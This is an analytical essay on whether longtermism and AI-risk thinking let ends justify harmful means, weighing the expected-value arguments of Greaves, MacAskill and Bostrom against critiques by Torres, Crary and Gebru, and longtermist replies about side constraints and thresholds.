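# The charge that longtermism and AI-risk thinking let the ends justify the means

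## The critics, the view they attack and three different charges

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. It took shape in the 2010s among philosophers at Oxford and within effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. It has also influenced many donors' and researchers' thinking about the risk that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Since 2021 a group of critics, chief among them the philosophers Émile P. Torres and Alice Crary and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, have argued that this is a dangerous way to think. The popular version of their complaint is that longtermists let the ends justify the means, because if trillions of future lives depend on what people do now, almost any harm done to protect them starts to look worthwhile.

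That popular form runs together three complaints which need quite different answers. To see why, it helps to start with the sums.

### Where the large numbers come from

Two Oxford philosophers, Greaves and MacAskill (2021), give the most careful statement of the view in *The case for strong longtermism*. Strong longtermism is the view that the far future, meaning anything more than about a hundred years away, should be the top priority. Their argument relies on expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning $500 has an expected value of $5. Similarly, because the future may hold a very large number of people, even a very small chance of affecting them can have a large expected value.

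If humanity lasts about a million years, which is typical for a mammal species, with ten billion lives in each century, there are 10¹⁴ lives still to come. Space settlement and conscious computer programs would raise that figure, to 10⁴⁵ in the most expansive scenario that Greaves and MacAskill consider. They use 10²⁴ as their main estimate and keep 10¹⁴ for readers who doubt such scenarios.

Now suppose somebody reduces existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Say they cut the near-term chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻² and a millionth is 10⁻⁶, so the cut is 10⁻⁸:

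10¹⁴ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶ lives

So this tiny reduction is worth as much as saving a million people even on the cautious figure, and ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) people on the main estimate.

Greaves and MacAskill then compare spending on bednets with spending on AI safety. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. The billion would therefore reduce the risk by 10⁻⁵, and each $100 would reduce it by 10⁻¹². Each $100 would save an expected 100 lives on their cautious estimate of the number of future lives, and a trillion on their main estimate.

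The argument depends heavily on the AI estimate. With only 10¹⁴ future lives, further asteroid detection falls far short of bednets, and pandemic preparedness falls slightly short. AI spending still beats bednets easily, but Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard quantitative evidence supports the AI estimate. With 10²⁴ future lives, everything on their list beats bednets, but most of those people would live off Earth or inside computers.

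The other calculation that critics often cite is from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term "existential risk" in 2002. His 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* starts with a modest version. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years, that makes 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Cutting existential risk by 10⁻⁸ is then worth 10⁸ lives or, as Bostrom puts it, a hundred times the value of a million lives.

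Then he turns to 10⁵⁴. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, an essay for Current Affairs, Torres presents this as a number of conscious beings. It is actually a number of subjective life-years, lived by emulations of human brains running on computers, and Bostrom converts it into 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gives the estimate a 1% chance of being right, leaving 10⁵⁰ expected lives. He then imagines reducing existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰:

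10⁵² lives × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

But Bostrom puts the result at a hundred billion times the value of a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His inputs imply a multiple ten billion times larger. Torres's error is a factor of a hundred. Neither error changes the argument, which is perhaps a reason to be uneasy about it, since an error of ten orders of magnitude would invalidate an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

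All these sums also depend on the moral assumption that a life that begins because humanity survived counts as much as the life of someone alive today whom a donor rescues. Torres illustrates this with a choice between two buttons. One saves a million living people, and the other very slightly raises the chance that 10¹⁴ unborn people will come to exist. Torres says that Greaves and MacAskill would have to flip a coin, and finds this appalling because the unborn people are merely possible people, who will exist only if certain choices are made.

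The equivalence does follow from total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, whoever has it. Greaves and MacAskill start by assuming that ranking of outcomes, and argue that their conclusion still holds under several ways of relaxing the assumption.

Ranking outcomes is different from deciding what people may do. Consequentialists hold that an act is right if and only if it brings about the best outcome, so for them no kind of act is wrong in itself. Most other moral philosophers accept some side constraints, limits such as "do not kill the innocent" that bind even when breaking them would lead to a better outcome. Greaves and MacAskill do not assume consequentialism, and their main comparison focuses on the far-future benefits that society can get without doing net harm in the near future.

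### The critics

Torres published a book in 2017 defending the general idea of longtermism and spent several months as a visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Torres's break with the view became public in 2021 with a short self-published book, followed by the Current Affairs essay in July and another in Aeon that autumn. In the Aeon essay, *Against longtermism*, Torres writes as a "former longtermist" and calls the view possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world. In Salon in 2022, Torres distinguished a "moderate" longtermism, which MacAskill defends in his bestseller *What We Owe the Future*, from the "radical" kind that is Torres's main target.

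Crary, who teaches at the New School for Social Research in New York, started instead by criticizing EA and its consequentialist roots. *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021) took most of its examples from animal charities. She turned to the long-term future in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023). By then the crypto exchange FTX, one of the movement's biggest funders, had gone bankrupt, and the press was treating longtermists much more harshly.

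Gebru, a researcher on the ethics of AI, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after leaving Google. She and Torres co-wrote *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), which links a family of ideologies that includes longtermism to the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do.

### Neglect, licence and cover

The charge of neglect is that longtermists direct help to the far future instead of to people who are suffering now. The charge of licence is that longtermism permits actively harming people for the sake of the far future. The charge of cover is that powerful people use a grand end to excuse what they were going to do anyway.

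Only licence is strictly a case of "the ends justify the means". A donor who funds pandemic preparedness and not bednets fails to save some children from malaria, but their deaths are not a means to anything, because the pandemic work would go just as well if they lived. In a case of licence, harming the victim serves the goal, as in the mathematician Olle Häggström's thought experiment about a nuclear strike on Germany, which Torres has used. The charge of cover could hold even if nobody believed the theory, for example if a company recited longtermist arguments in bad faith.

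The critics switch between the three charges quite often. In the Aeon essay, Torres warns that longtermism could make it likelier that living people "suffer extreme harms, even death". That sounds like a charge of licence, but the reason Torres gives next is that longtermists take a relaxed view of climate change, which is a charge of neglect. Crary moves from neglect to licence. She begins with longtermists' dismissiveness towards disasters short of extinction, and within a few paragraphs argues that their calculations would justify "almost any means", including steps that lead to the deaths of millions. Torres puts the charge of licence most plainly in the New Statesman, asking what could be ruled out for someone who thinks that the end justifies the means and that the end is a paradise of infinite value.

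The charge that longtermism and AI-risk thinking provide cover for AI companies became prominent later. Gebru and Torres accuse those building AGI of using talk of safety and of benefiting humanity to evade accountability. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) argues that longtermists have given AI executives a moral argument for treating AGI as philanthropy, and so for playing down the damage their companies do.

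Each charge also needs a different rebuttal. The charge of neglect could hold even if longtermists would never hurt anyone. The charge of licence concerns what the theory would allow, so individual longtermists cannot rebut it by giving generously to the poor.

### Neglect: the dispute over climate change

Torres begins the Current Affairs essay with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of work on existential risk. Tallinn had told CNBC that climate change would not be an existential risk except in a runaway scenario. Torres thinks this follows from longtermism. If what matters most is that humanity reaches its long future, then a disaster from which humanity recovers counts for little, however many people it kills. Torres writes in Aeon that, on this view, even a climate catastrophe that cut the population by 75% for two thousand years would be a "small blip".

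This has some textual support. Bostrom once described a recoverable collapse of civilisation as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, put the chance of existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI.

Avital Balwit, then a researcher at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, replied to both essays. She objected partly to how the "misstep" line was quoted, because in the next sentence Bostrom suggests that we should perhaps view both kinds of disaster as unimaginably bad. Torres answered that this phrase has almost no influence on Bostrom's thinking, while the concept of existential risk has a great deal. Both points seem right. Bostrom is clearly not indifferent to massacres, but neglect is about where money and effort go, and expressing horror does not change that.

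Balwit's more important reply was that longtermists are asking where a bit of extra effort would do the most good, not how society should divide up all its resources. She estimated that philanthropists spend $5 billion to $9 billion a year on climate, and governments and companies hundreds of billions more, while all longtermist causes get roughly $200 million. Someone could consistently believe that the world should spend far more on climate change and still give their own next dollar to biosecurity.

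This is a good answer to anyone who says that longtermists do not care about the climate, a claim Torres denies having made. It works less well as a defence of strong longtermism. Greaves and MacAskill mainly discuss how a whole society should spend its money, and they say that many of society's current priorities would change if it adopted their views. They add in a footnote that neglectedness is crucial to the argument, and that they are unsure whether it would still hold if 10% of world GDP already went to the best long-term projects.

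So the advice is about where the next dollar should go, but it could stay the same for a very long time. On their main estimate, $100 spent on AI risk does forty trillion times as much good as $100 spent on bednets. Diminishing returns would have to erase that whole advantage before the next dollar should go to malaria instead. On the cautious estimate the ratio is 4,000, so returns would still have to fall a long way.

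Crary has a narrower objection that does not depend on the moral theory. She asks why environmental damage should rank so far below a robot takeover when Ord himself thinks it could lead to extinction indirectly, by causing political instability that makes other dangers worse. She suspects that longtermists rank AI higher because it looks like the kind of problem they have the tools to fix. A longtermist can reply that indirect risks may be real and still be smaller than the risk from AI. But that reply relies on Ord's odds, which are one well-informed person's best guesses.

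### Neglect: the dispute over Beckstead's passage

The most heated argument is about a few sentences in a 2013 doctoral dissertation by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who later helped to direct longtermist funding. Beckstead accepted that by ordinary humanitarian standards, saving a life matters about equally in rich and poor countries. But he noted that richer countries have more innovation and more productive workers, so saving a life there may have larger ripple effects on the future. It now seemed more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country was "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal.

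Torres took this as a sign that longtermism supports white supremacy, meaning a system that preserves racial advantage. Crary cited the same argument as evidence of a racist strain in longtermist thought.

Balwit answered that Beckstead was comparing knock-on effects and regarded the lives themselves as equally valuable. She also pointed to his condition "other things being equal", which isn't met because a donation can save many more lives in a poor country. If saving a life costs a hundred times more in a rich country, the knock-on effects would have to be more than a hundred times larger to change the advice on where to give. Beckstead had joined Giving What We Can in 2010, when it dealt only with global poverty, and served on its board.

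Torres granted that Beckstead's giving was admirable but thought it beside the point. Torres argued that a theory has gone seriously wrong if it implies that we should care more about saving people in rich countries than in poor ones, even if practical facts happen to block that conclusion. Torres compared it to a theory that implies we should kill babies, with only contingent reasons against doing so.

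The comparison is poor, since killing babies belongs under the charge of licence and Beckstead was writing about whom to rescue. A closer parallel would be a hospital that ranked patients for a scarce organ by their economic output. It would kill nobody, but most people would still think it was doing something wrong. Torres is also right that the passage is not a stray remark. Once the value of saving someone depends mainly on ripple effects over millions of years, the equal worth of the people themselves has very little influence on the ranking. Poor people then keep their place in it mostly because bednets are cheap.

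## Torres's argument that huge stakes license harm

The charge of licence is graver than the charge of neglect, since it concerns what longtermists might do to people and not only whom they fail to help. Torres makes it at greatest length in the Aeon essay of October 2021. Torres does not set the argument out in steps there, but it needs four premises:

1. When a merely possible person never comes to exist, that is a loss comparable to a death.
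2. The best act is the one with the highest expected value, so a tiny cut in the risk of extinction can outweigh enormous harm to living people.
3. Nothing else limits what people may do.
4. Some harmful acts would cut the risk of extinction, or powerful people will come to believe that they would.

If all four are true, longtermism licenses atrocity, or at least gives a powerful believer a reason to commit one.

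Torres connects this with a warning about war that the philosopher Thomas Nagel gave in the 1970s. Nagel warned that once leaders are allowed to appeal to a greater good, speculation about future peace and prosperity can ease the consciences of people who have killed children. The greater good that longtermists appeal to is far larger than the goods used to justify wars.

Even Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher whose work helped to inspire EA, has shared this worry. Torres quotes his 2021 article in *A Harmful Idea*, a line-by-line reply to Balwit. In the article, Singer credited Torres with pointing out that today's problems seem almost insignificant from a longtermist viewpoint, which can also supply "a rationale for doing almost anything" to keep humanity going until it settles space. As a utilitarian, Singer can hardly object to weighing lives against each other, but he seems to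 worry about doing so when trillions of lives are on one side.

Premise 3 extends the argument from neglecting people to harming them. The philosopher Kieran Setiya shows this in *The New Moral Mathematics*, where he imagines a choice between saving a million people today and reducing the chance of extinction by 0.0001%. If at least 8 trillion lives are at stake, the reduction is worth 8 million lives in expectation, so the million should be left to die. Setiya adds that a utilitarian must even kill a million people if that is what it takes to achieve the same reduction.

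Most longtermists reject premise 3 and say that some acts are wrong even when their calculated benefits outweigh their harms. The other premises still matter, because a president or billionaire who accepted such calculations might not think those acts were wrong.

### A nuclear attack on Germany

Torres's main illustration comes from Häggström's 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*. Häggström imagines the head of the CIA telling the US president that an unidentified lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Häggström feared that a president who took Bostrom's arithmetic literally might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

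About 84 million people live in Germany. On the cautious figure of 10¹⁴ future lives, removing the threat is worth:

10¹⁴ lives × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁸ lives

So the attack saves 100 million people in expectation and kills 84 million, for a net gain of 16 million. It would be absurd if only people alive today counted, because a one-in-a-million chance of losing all eight billion of them amounts to only 8,000 expected deaths. The attack breaks even at 84 trillion future lives, so it produces a net loss on Setiya's figure of 8 trillion and a small net gain on the cautious figure of 100 trillion.

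But the attack might itself raise the risk of extinction. On the cautious figure, the president's gain of 16 million lives disappears if the attack raises that risk by 16 million ÷ 10¹⁴, or about 1.6 in 10 million. The margin changes with the size of the future:

| Future lives | Expected lives saved by removing the threat | Added extinction risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10¹² | 8 million | None needed; the attack already fails |
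| 10¹⁴ | 100 million | 0.16 in a million |
| 10¹⁶ | 10 billion | 0.99 in a million |
| 10²⁴ | 10¹⁸ | Just under 1 in a million |

With larger populations, the German deaths become negligible in the calculation, and the result depends only on whether the attack would create more extinction risk than it removes. It very probably would. Suppose the attack has a 1% chance of starting a wider nuclear war, and such a war has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing human extinction. That adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, ten times the risk from the lunatic. The president could also ask the German government for a manhunt, which would have a far better expected outcome by the same calculation.

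Someone who calculated competently would therefore not attack Germany. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because 84 million murders barely affect the calculation when weighed against the main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives. If the president somehow knew that the attack would not escalate and that no manhunt could succeed, the calculation would favor attacking.

The example proves that premises 1 to 3 set no fixed limit on how many people one may kill for even a small reduction in risk, but it doesn't prove that actual longtermists have any reason to attack anyone, let alone that they would.

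### Whether people who never exist are a loss

Torres attacks premise 1 with a variation on the trolley problem. In the original, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In Torres's version, one person is still on the side track and the main track is empty, but if the trolley stays on course, five merely possible people will never be born, for some complicated causal reason. Torres says Beckstead would apparently still throw the switch and kill the one actual person.

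In a companion case about torture, Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, timed to kill a million people in 1,000 years. Suzy creates a technology that will stop a million people from being born in 1,000 years. If both remove the same amount of wellbeing, anyone who would torture Joey to prevent the loss should be willing to torture Suzy too. Torres thinks torturing Suzy would be plainly wrong, whatever one decides about Joey.

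Both cases mix up how bad an outcome is with what one may do to prevent it. A longtermist could think five non-births are worse than one death and still refuse to kill to prevent them. But the intuition doesn't depend on the killing. Given a choice between dragging one person off the tracks and doing something that leads to five extra births next century, surely most people would save the person on the tracks. That is good evidence against treating a non-birth as being as bad as a death.

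Balwit's counterexample is a world where everyone discovers that they are sterile. Many people would grieve for the children they had wanted. Beyond that grief, Balwit thinks it would also be bad that nobody would be left to hear music or laugh at a joke. Torres disagrees, arguing that nobody mourns Jack, a merely possible person who could have been born twenty years ago and now never will be, so there is no reason to mourn billions of people like him.

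The sterility case supports Balwit's argument less clearly than it needs to. The last generation would grow old with nobody to look after them, and much of what they valued would lose its point, so it is hard to be sure that our horror is about the missing people. The Jack case doesn't settle the matter either, because someone can be untroubled by a single missing birth and still think it would be terrible for humanity to end.

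How much this matters depends on the size of the future. Suppose a possible life counts for a thousandth of an actual one. On the cautious figure, the attack on Germany then saves the equivalent of 100,000 people and kills 84 million, so the argument fails. On the main estimate, the argument holds unless a possible life counts for less than about one ten-billionth of an actual one. So Torres needs to defend a weight close to zero, and Balwit's modest claim that there is *some* further badness is enough for the large numbers to matter.

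Torres does have a consistent position close to zero, which is that it is wrong to leave nuclear waste for whoever is alive in 5,000 years, but nobody has a duty to make sure that anyone is alive then. This position also covers another of Balwit's examples, an asteroid due in 200 years, because it would kill people who exist by then. Torres acknowledges that the view has difficulties but doesn't discuss them. For example, if a happy life that never starts is no loss, it is hard to explain why creating a life of pure misery would be bad, since that person doesn't exist beforehand either.

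### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Premise 2 has a weakness that decision theorists call fanaticism, which means preferring a tiny chance of an enormous good to the certainty of a large one. Maximizing expected value leads to fanaticism because a big enough prize makes a gamble look better however long the odds. Suppose a donor can either save a million people for certain or take a 1-in-10²⁰ chance of saving 10²⁷. The gamble has the higher expected value, ten million lives, but it will almost certainly save no one.

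In the Aeon essay, Torres says that some longtermists embrace the word "fanaticism". Balwit replied that Torres had cited one paper in favour of fanaticism and ignored several that treat it as a serious problem. She was right about the literature. Bostrom wrote a short dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so vast that even a minute chance of it outweighs the loss. Greaves and MacAskill list fanaticism among the weakest points in their own case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the danger from AI, says in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* that anyone who plans a life around 1-in-10,000 chances of a huge payoff is almost certainly doomed in practice, except where people have underestimated the chance.

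Torres thinks the problem is worse than longtermists admit. Some physicists have speculated that a civilisation could escape the death of this universe by tunnelling into another one, perhaps over and over. If there is any chance of that, the expected number of future people is infinite. A one-in-a-million chance of an infinite good then has the same expected value as a one-in-a-trillion chance, so comparing expected values no longer distinguishes a sensible plan from a silly one.

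Nobody has found an agreed way to avoid fanaticism. Ignoring risks below some cutoff has odd results, because a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, taken a million times, adds up to a 63% chance. Still, people who reject fanaticism have a decent reason to refuse both the attack on Germany and Bostrom's calculation with a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point.

That refusal gives only limited protection against arguments for doing harm. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied to an earlier short book by Torres that the real probabilities are probably not tiny. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at 1 in 6, and Belfield thinks good policy could reduce the risk by between 1% and 10%. This is a good defence of spending money on the problem, but a large probability also strengthens the case for harming people to reduce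 the risk. If an act of violence really would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million of the people alive today in expectation, so one could argue for it without fanaticism and without counting future people.

### What Bostrom says about force and surveillance

Torres supports premise 4 with two examples from Bostrom's writing of harmful acts that longtermists might think worth doing. According to Torres, Bostrom endorses pre-emptive war "to ensure that we create a posthuman civilization" and apparently endorses invasive global surveillance.

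The passage on war is in Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He imagines that a leading laboratory has just built a machine that can assemble almost anything atom by atom. Designs for self-replicating devices that could destroy the biosphere are already on the internet, defences are much harder to build, and other laboratories will soon have the machine too. Most countries agree to regulate it, but some refuse. Bostrom would have the others first put pressure on them and, if all persuasion fails, use force or the threat of force. He says that states should not take a pre-emptive strike lightly, but that they must not shirk the responsibility to launch one where inaction would "with high probability" lead to existential catastrophe.

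So Bostrom does endorse pre-emptive force, but only as a last resort and no more of it than necessary. He adds that it may be right to compensate the people of the country attacked, many of whom will bear little or no blame. The aim in this scenario is to prevent the destruction of the biosphere, so Torres's phrase about a posthuman civilisation is inaccurate. The mistake is partly excusable, because Bostrom's definition of existential risk in that paper also covers a permanent halt in technological progress. He doesn't say he would approve of force to prevent that, but a reader could wonder whether he would.

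Bostrom's case differs from Häggström's lunatic because Bostrom requires the probability of catastrophe to be high. At a high probability, the death of everyone now alive would be reason enough to act, so his argument doesn't depend on trillions of future people. Its weakness is that the state taking action would also judge whether the probability is high. Bostrom would let a powerful state act alone, and he insists that it cannot wait for a demonstration of the danger, since the demonstration "might itself be the end". A state can misjudge such a threat, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq, a year after the paper came out, over weapons that turned out not to exist.

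Bostrom is much more guarded about surveillance. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he asks what would happen if somebody discovered an easy way for any individual to destroy a city. If even one person in a million wanted to do it and couldn't be deterred, civilisation would not survive for long. States could protect themselves only by watching everybody closely enough to catch each attempt in preparation. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, computers analyse the feed, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He also thinks that after a few great cities were lost, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

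That last remark is a prediction about public opinion, not a recommendation. Bostrom calls the protection that surveillance and strong global governance would offer "a considerable reason in favor" of both. But he warns that they could entrench despots or allow an intolerant majority to crush dissent, and he offers "no judgment about the overall balance". Torres has good grounds for saying that Bostrom wants people to consider such a system seriously, but "endorsement" is too strong. Still, Bostrom spends pages of the paper on the benefits and, by his own account, says "almost nothing" about the drawbacks, so readers are bound to form an impression of where he leans.

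Belfield thinks Bostrom has misjudged where the danger comes from. States and large companies have produced most of the existential risks so far, so watching every individual would have small benefits and large downsides. A longtermist can therefore oppose the Panopticon on longtermist grounds. As with Germany, however, the objection depends on the facts, and it would no longer hold if lone individuals became the main threat.

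Premise 4 can also be true if powerful people merely believe that harm would help. Balwit granted that utopian ideologies have led to some of the worst atrocities in recent history, and that it is an open question whether longtermism is more prone to this than other creeds. But she thought the people involved were unusually careful not to cause harm. She also said that nobody treats other philosophy papers, such as those on trolley problems, as direct advice. Torres answered that the study of existential risk, like climate science, has an activist side that aims to change what governments and very rich people do. That seems right, since Bostrom's section on pre-emption is explicitly advice for states.

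The critics lack an example of longtermism being used to justify harm. In *Phil Torres’ article*, an Effective Altruism Forum thread about the Current Affairs essay, one commenter could think of no proposal that was excellent for future generations and awful for people alive today. Another replied that a theory spanning millions of years has to be judged on where its logic leads, as well as on its current projects. Both can be right, since the theory may permit such harm without anyone having yet acted on it.

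### The quarrel over quotations

Much of the bad feeling between the two sides is about how Torres quotes people. The most important example is Bostrom's line that "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk, which Torres quoted without its opening words, "For standard utilitarians". Balwit objected that Bostrom was exploring what follows from a theory he doesn't hold, and that he isn't even a consequentialist.

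She is right that the omission matters. Without the opening words, Bostrom seems to be telling everyone what to do, when he is describing what utilitarians should conclude. The omission was also unnecessary, since Torres's argument is about what follows if one accepts a theory of this kind. A better quotation was available in *Existential Risks*, where Bostrom says, with no mention of utilitarians, that reducing existential risk should be "a dominant consideration" for anyone acting out of concern for humankind as a whole. But he then calls the principle a rule of thumb at best, because there are clearly other moral objectives, and this is hard to reconcile with premise 3.

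The omission after "a small misstep for mankind" is less damaging. The missing sentence, which Balwit quoted in Bostrom's defence, begins by calling an existential catastrophe "qualitatively distinct" from a mere collapse of civilisation, which is the distinction Torres objects to.

Torres's general answer to all this is that the target is the view Bostrom articulates, not Bostrom himself. That is a fair reply for the argument from the four premises, since a theory can license atrocities even if the philosopher who worked it out would be horrified by them. But it doesn't help when Torres reports what Bostrom endorses, because then Bostrom's exact words are the evidence.

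It also does not answer Häggström, who supports longtermism and offered the German example as a warning about how not to apply it. After the Current Affairs essay appeared, he complained in *Phil Torres’ article* that Torres had repeatedly cited his work as if he shared Torres's opposition to longtermism. He had raised this with Torres at length in 2020 and got no sympathy. In the Aeon essay that autumn, Torres did mention that Häggström "perplexingly" tends to speak well of longtermism, which grudgingly corrects the record. But Häggström's position is not perplexing if one can accept that the far future matters enormously without accepting premise 3.

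Belfield, writing from the longtermist side, conceded that many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", and that Bostrom, in his early writing, was too fond of showing that the argument still worked on absurdly small numbers. He argued that Ord, Greaves and MacAskill had since revised the case so that it no longer depended on total utilitarianism or trillions of simulated people. The revision was still under way while Torres was writing. A commenter in the same forum thread complained that *The case for strong longtermism* said one can often ignore all the effects of an act in its first hundred or even thousand years, then learned that Greaves and MacAskill had already removed the line.

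## Whether moral limits hold when the stakes are enormous

Longtermists have different reasons for rejecting Torres's third premise, that only expected value limits what people may do. Some hold that certain acts are off limits. Others think that harmful schemes nearly always backfire, or that nobody should be sure enough of one moral theory to kill for it. A more defensive reply is that critics could make the same charge against anyone who takes war or climate change seriously.

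### Side constraints

The best-known longtermists say they accept firm rules about how to treat people. In August 2022 MacAskill wrote on Twitter that he rejected the utilitarian idea that the ends always justify the means and endorsed "moral side-constraints (don't violate people's rights!)". Bramble (2023) quotes this in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, even though he is attacking longtermism. In *What We Owe the Future*, published the same month as the tweet, MacAskill says that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when harm would bring about the best outcome. Ord's advice to readers of *The Precipice* includes "Don't act without integrity".

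When Greaves and MacAskill turn from which outcomes are best to what people ought to do, they argue that a person ought to choose an option close to the best if a great deal is at stake, the personal sacrifice is comparatively small, and "there are no serious side-constraints". They say that decisions about where to give money and which career to follow meet these conditions. Their argument therefore doesn't require anyone to break a serious constraint, and they allow that some acts, such as torture, may be wrong however much is at stake.

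In a footnote to "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill ask whether their argument could justify atrocities. Their example is the French Revolution, which perhaps made the world more liberal and democratic in the long run. They think strong longtermism still wouldn't justify the guillotine, because when moral constraints are this serious, "something closer to absolutism or near-absolutism becomes much more plausible". They add that there is almost always another way to get a similar long-term benefit, and that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

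But the rest of their argument relies on high stakes weakening other duties. They cite Kant's notorious refusal to lie to save a friend's life, and note that in wartime people may have to give up luxuries, family life and their own safety. They conclude that a plausible non-consequentialist theory becomes "more consequentialist in output as the axiological stakes get higher", where the axiological stakes are how much better one outcome is than another. If duties give way as the stakes rise, why should the duty not to kill be an exception? In the footnote, they assert that it is close to being an exception, but don't argue for this. They also hedge, saying that "at least" it takes more than expected benefit to justify breaking such a constraint, without saying what more it would take.

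In *Staking Our Future*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen describes an earlier, bolder version of the argument, in which Greaves and MacAskill relied on the principle that constraints and personal prerogatives tend to be insignificant when the stakes are high. Mogensen rejects that principle. The 2021 wording is much easier to defend because it leaves out the cases that worry Torres.

### Where a threshold would fall

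Many philosophers who accept side constraints do not think they are absolute. Threshold deontology is the view that these constraints hold until the harm to be averted passes some very large amount. The Effective Altruism Forum post *in defense of stakes sensitivity* points out that even the most serious constraints can give way on this sort of view. It is hard to deny that they ever do, since most people think it would be madness to refuse to kill one innocent person to save a whole country.

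But a threshold that works well for ordinary disasters may not work for the numbers longtermists use. Suppose it is wrong to kill unless doing so saves at least 1,000 lives for each person killed. The table shows how much an act must reduce the risk of extinction to justify killing a million people, first if only expected value matters and then with the threshold.

| Lives at stake | Cut needed on expected value alone | Cut needed with the threshold |
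|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (people alive today) | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 8 |
| 10¹⁴ (cautious figure) | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 10¹⁵ |

If only living people count, the threshold is a serious barrier. On the cautious estimate of the future population, it is a weak one, because a 1-in-100,000 cut in the risk would meet it, and Greaves and MacAskill think $1 billion of AI safety spending would achieve that. Their estimate is also a good reason to spend the money and not kill anybody. A threshold ten times stricter is no harder to meet if the estimate of the future population also rises tenfold. If the whole future were certainly at stake, 10¹⁴ lives would pass any threshold that anyone is likely to propose.

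One response open to a threshold deontologist is to refuse to multiply the stakes by small probabilities, and to permit killing only if disaster is nearly certain and the killing would almost certainly prevent it. This rules out killing for a tiny reduction in risk, but it brings back the awkward question of where to put the cutoff.

Another response is that merely possible people do not count towards the threshold. When we set a constraint aside, it is plausibly because the people who would otherwise die have a very strong claim to be rescued. Someone who will never exist has no claim on anybody. Bramble goes further and argues that adding happy people to the world has no value in itself. He imagines a wand that creates trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe nobody will ever reach. If new happy lives were valuable in themselves, not using the wand would be extraordinarily bad,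 but it doesn't seem bad at all to Bramble.

Greaves and MacAskill reply to a related argument, that the good of future people cannot outweigh ordinary duties if our choice also changes who those people are. They object that this argument would also undermine the case for climate policy. Climate policy changes who will be born, and most of the damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born, but governments clearly ought to act. This is a good answer to anyone who would ignore future people altogether, but it doesn't answer the narrower view about thresholds. On that view, as in Torres's position on nuclear waste, we must protect whoever turns out to be alive but need not ensure that anyone is.

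A third response is to deny that small benefits to many people add up. Karri Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism is incompatible with a range of views that limit such adding, and Marina Moreno reaches a similar conclusion in Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (2022). Greaves and MacAskill object that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War would also have made only a tiny difference to any other person's prospects, but may still have had a duty to fight. They concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people.

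Torres doubts that longtermists' moral limits have any principled basis. MacAskill once argued that it can be right to take a job at a harmful company and give away the salary, since someone less generous would otherwise do the same work. He ruled out jobs such as concentration camp guard. In a 2023 interview, *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, Torres calls this distinction poorly motivated, because a sadist might take the guard's job if an altruist turned it down. Torres would be right if the distinction could be justified only by comparing outcomes. But a side constraint doesn't depend on comparing outcomes, and the guard takes part in murder whoever else might have applied.

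### Rules for people who reason badly

Consequentialists cannot appeal to side constraints in that way. They usually argue that the killing looks beneficial only to a naive consequentialist, someone who acts on a direct calculation of benefits and ignores error, side effects, trust and moral rules.

Yudkowsky gave an influential version of this argument in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He argued that humans evolved to seize power while sincerely believing that they were doing it for the good of the tribe. So if you are convinced that your cheating or killing would benefit everyone, your conviction is poor evidence, because you would probably be convinced even if they wouldn't benefit. He applied this to the trolley problem, replying that a philosopher can stipulate that one murder will certainly save five people, but a human can never be in a position to know that.

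Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the large EA funder Open Philanthropy, raised a related worry in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022), that maximizing one thing is dangerous when you may be wrong about what matters. He thought effective altruists had mostly avoided this danger because they were moderate people, which doesn't necessarily make their ideas safe.

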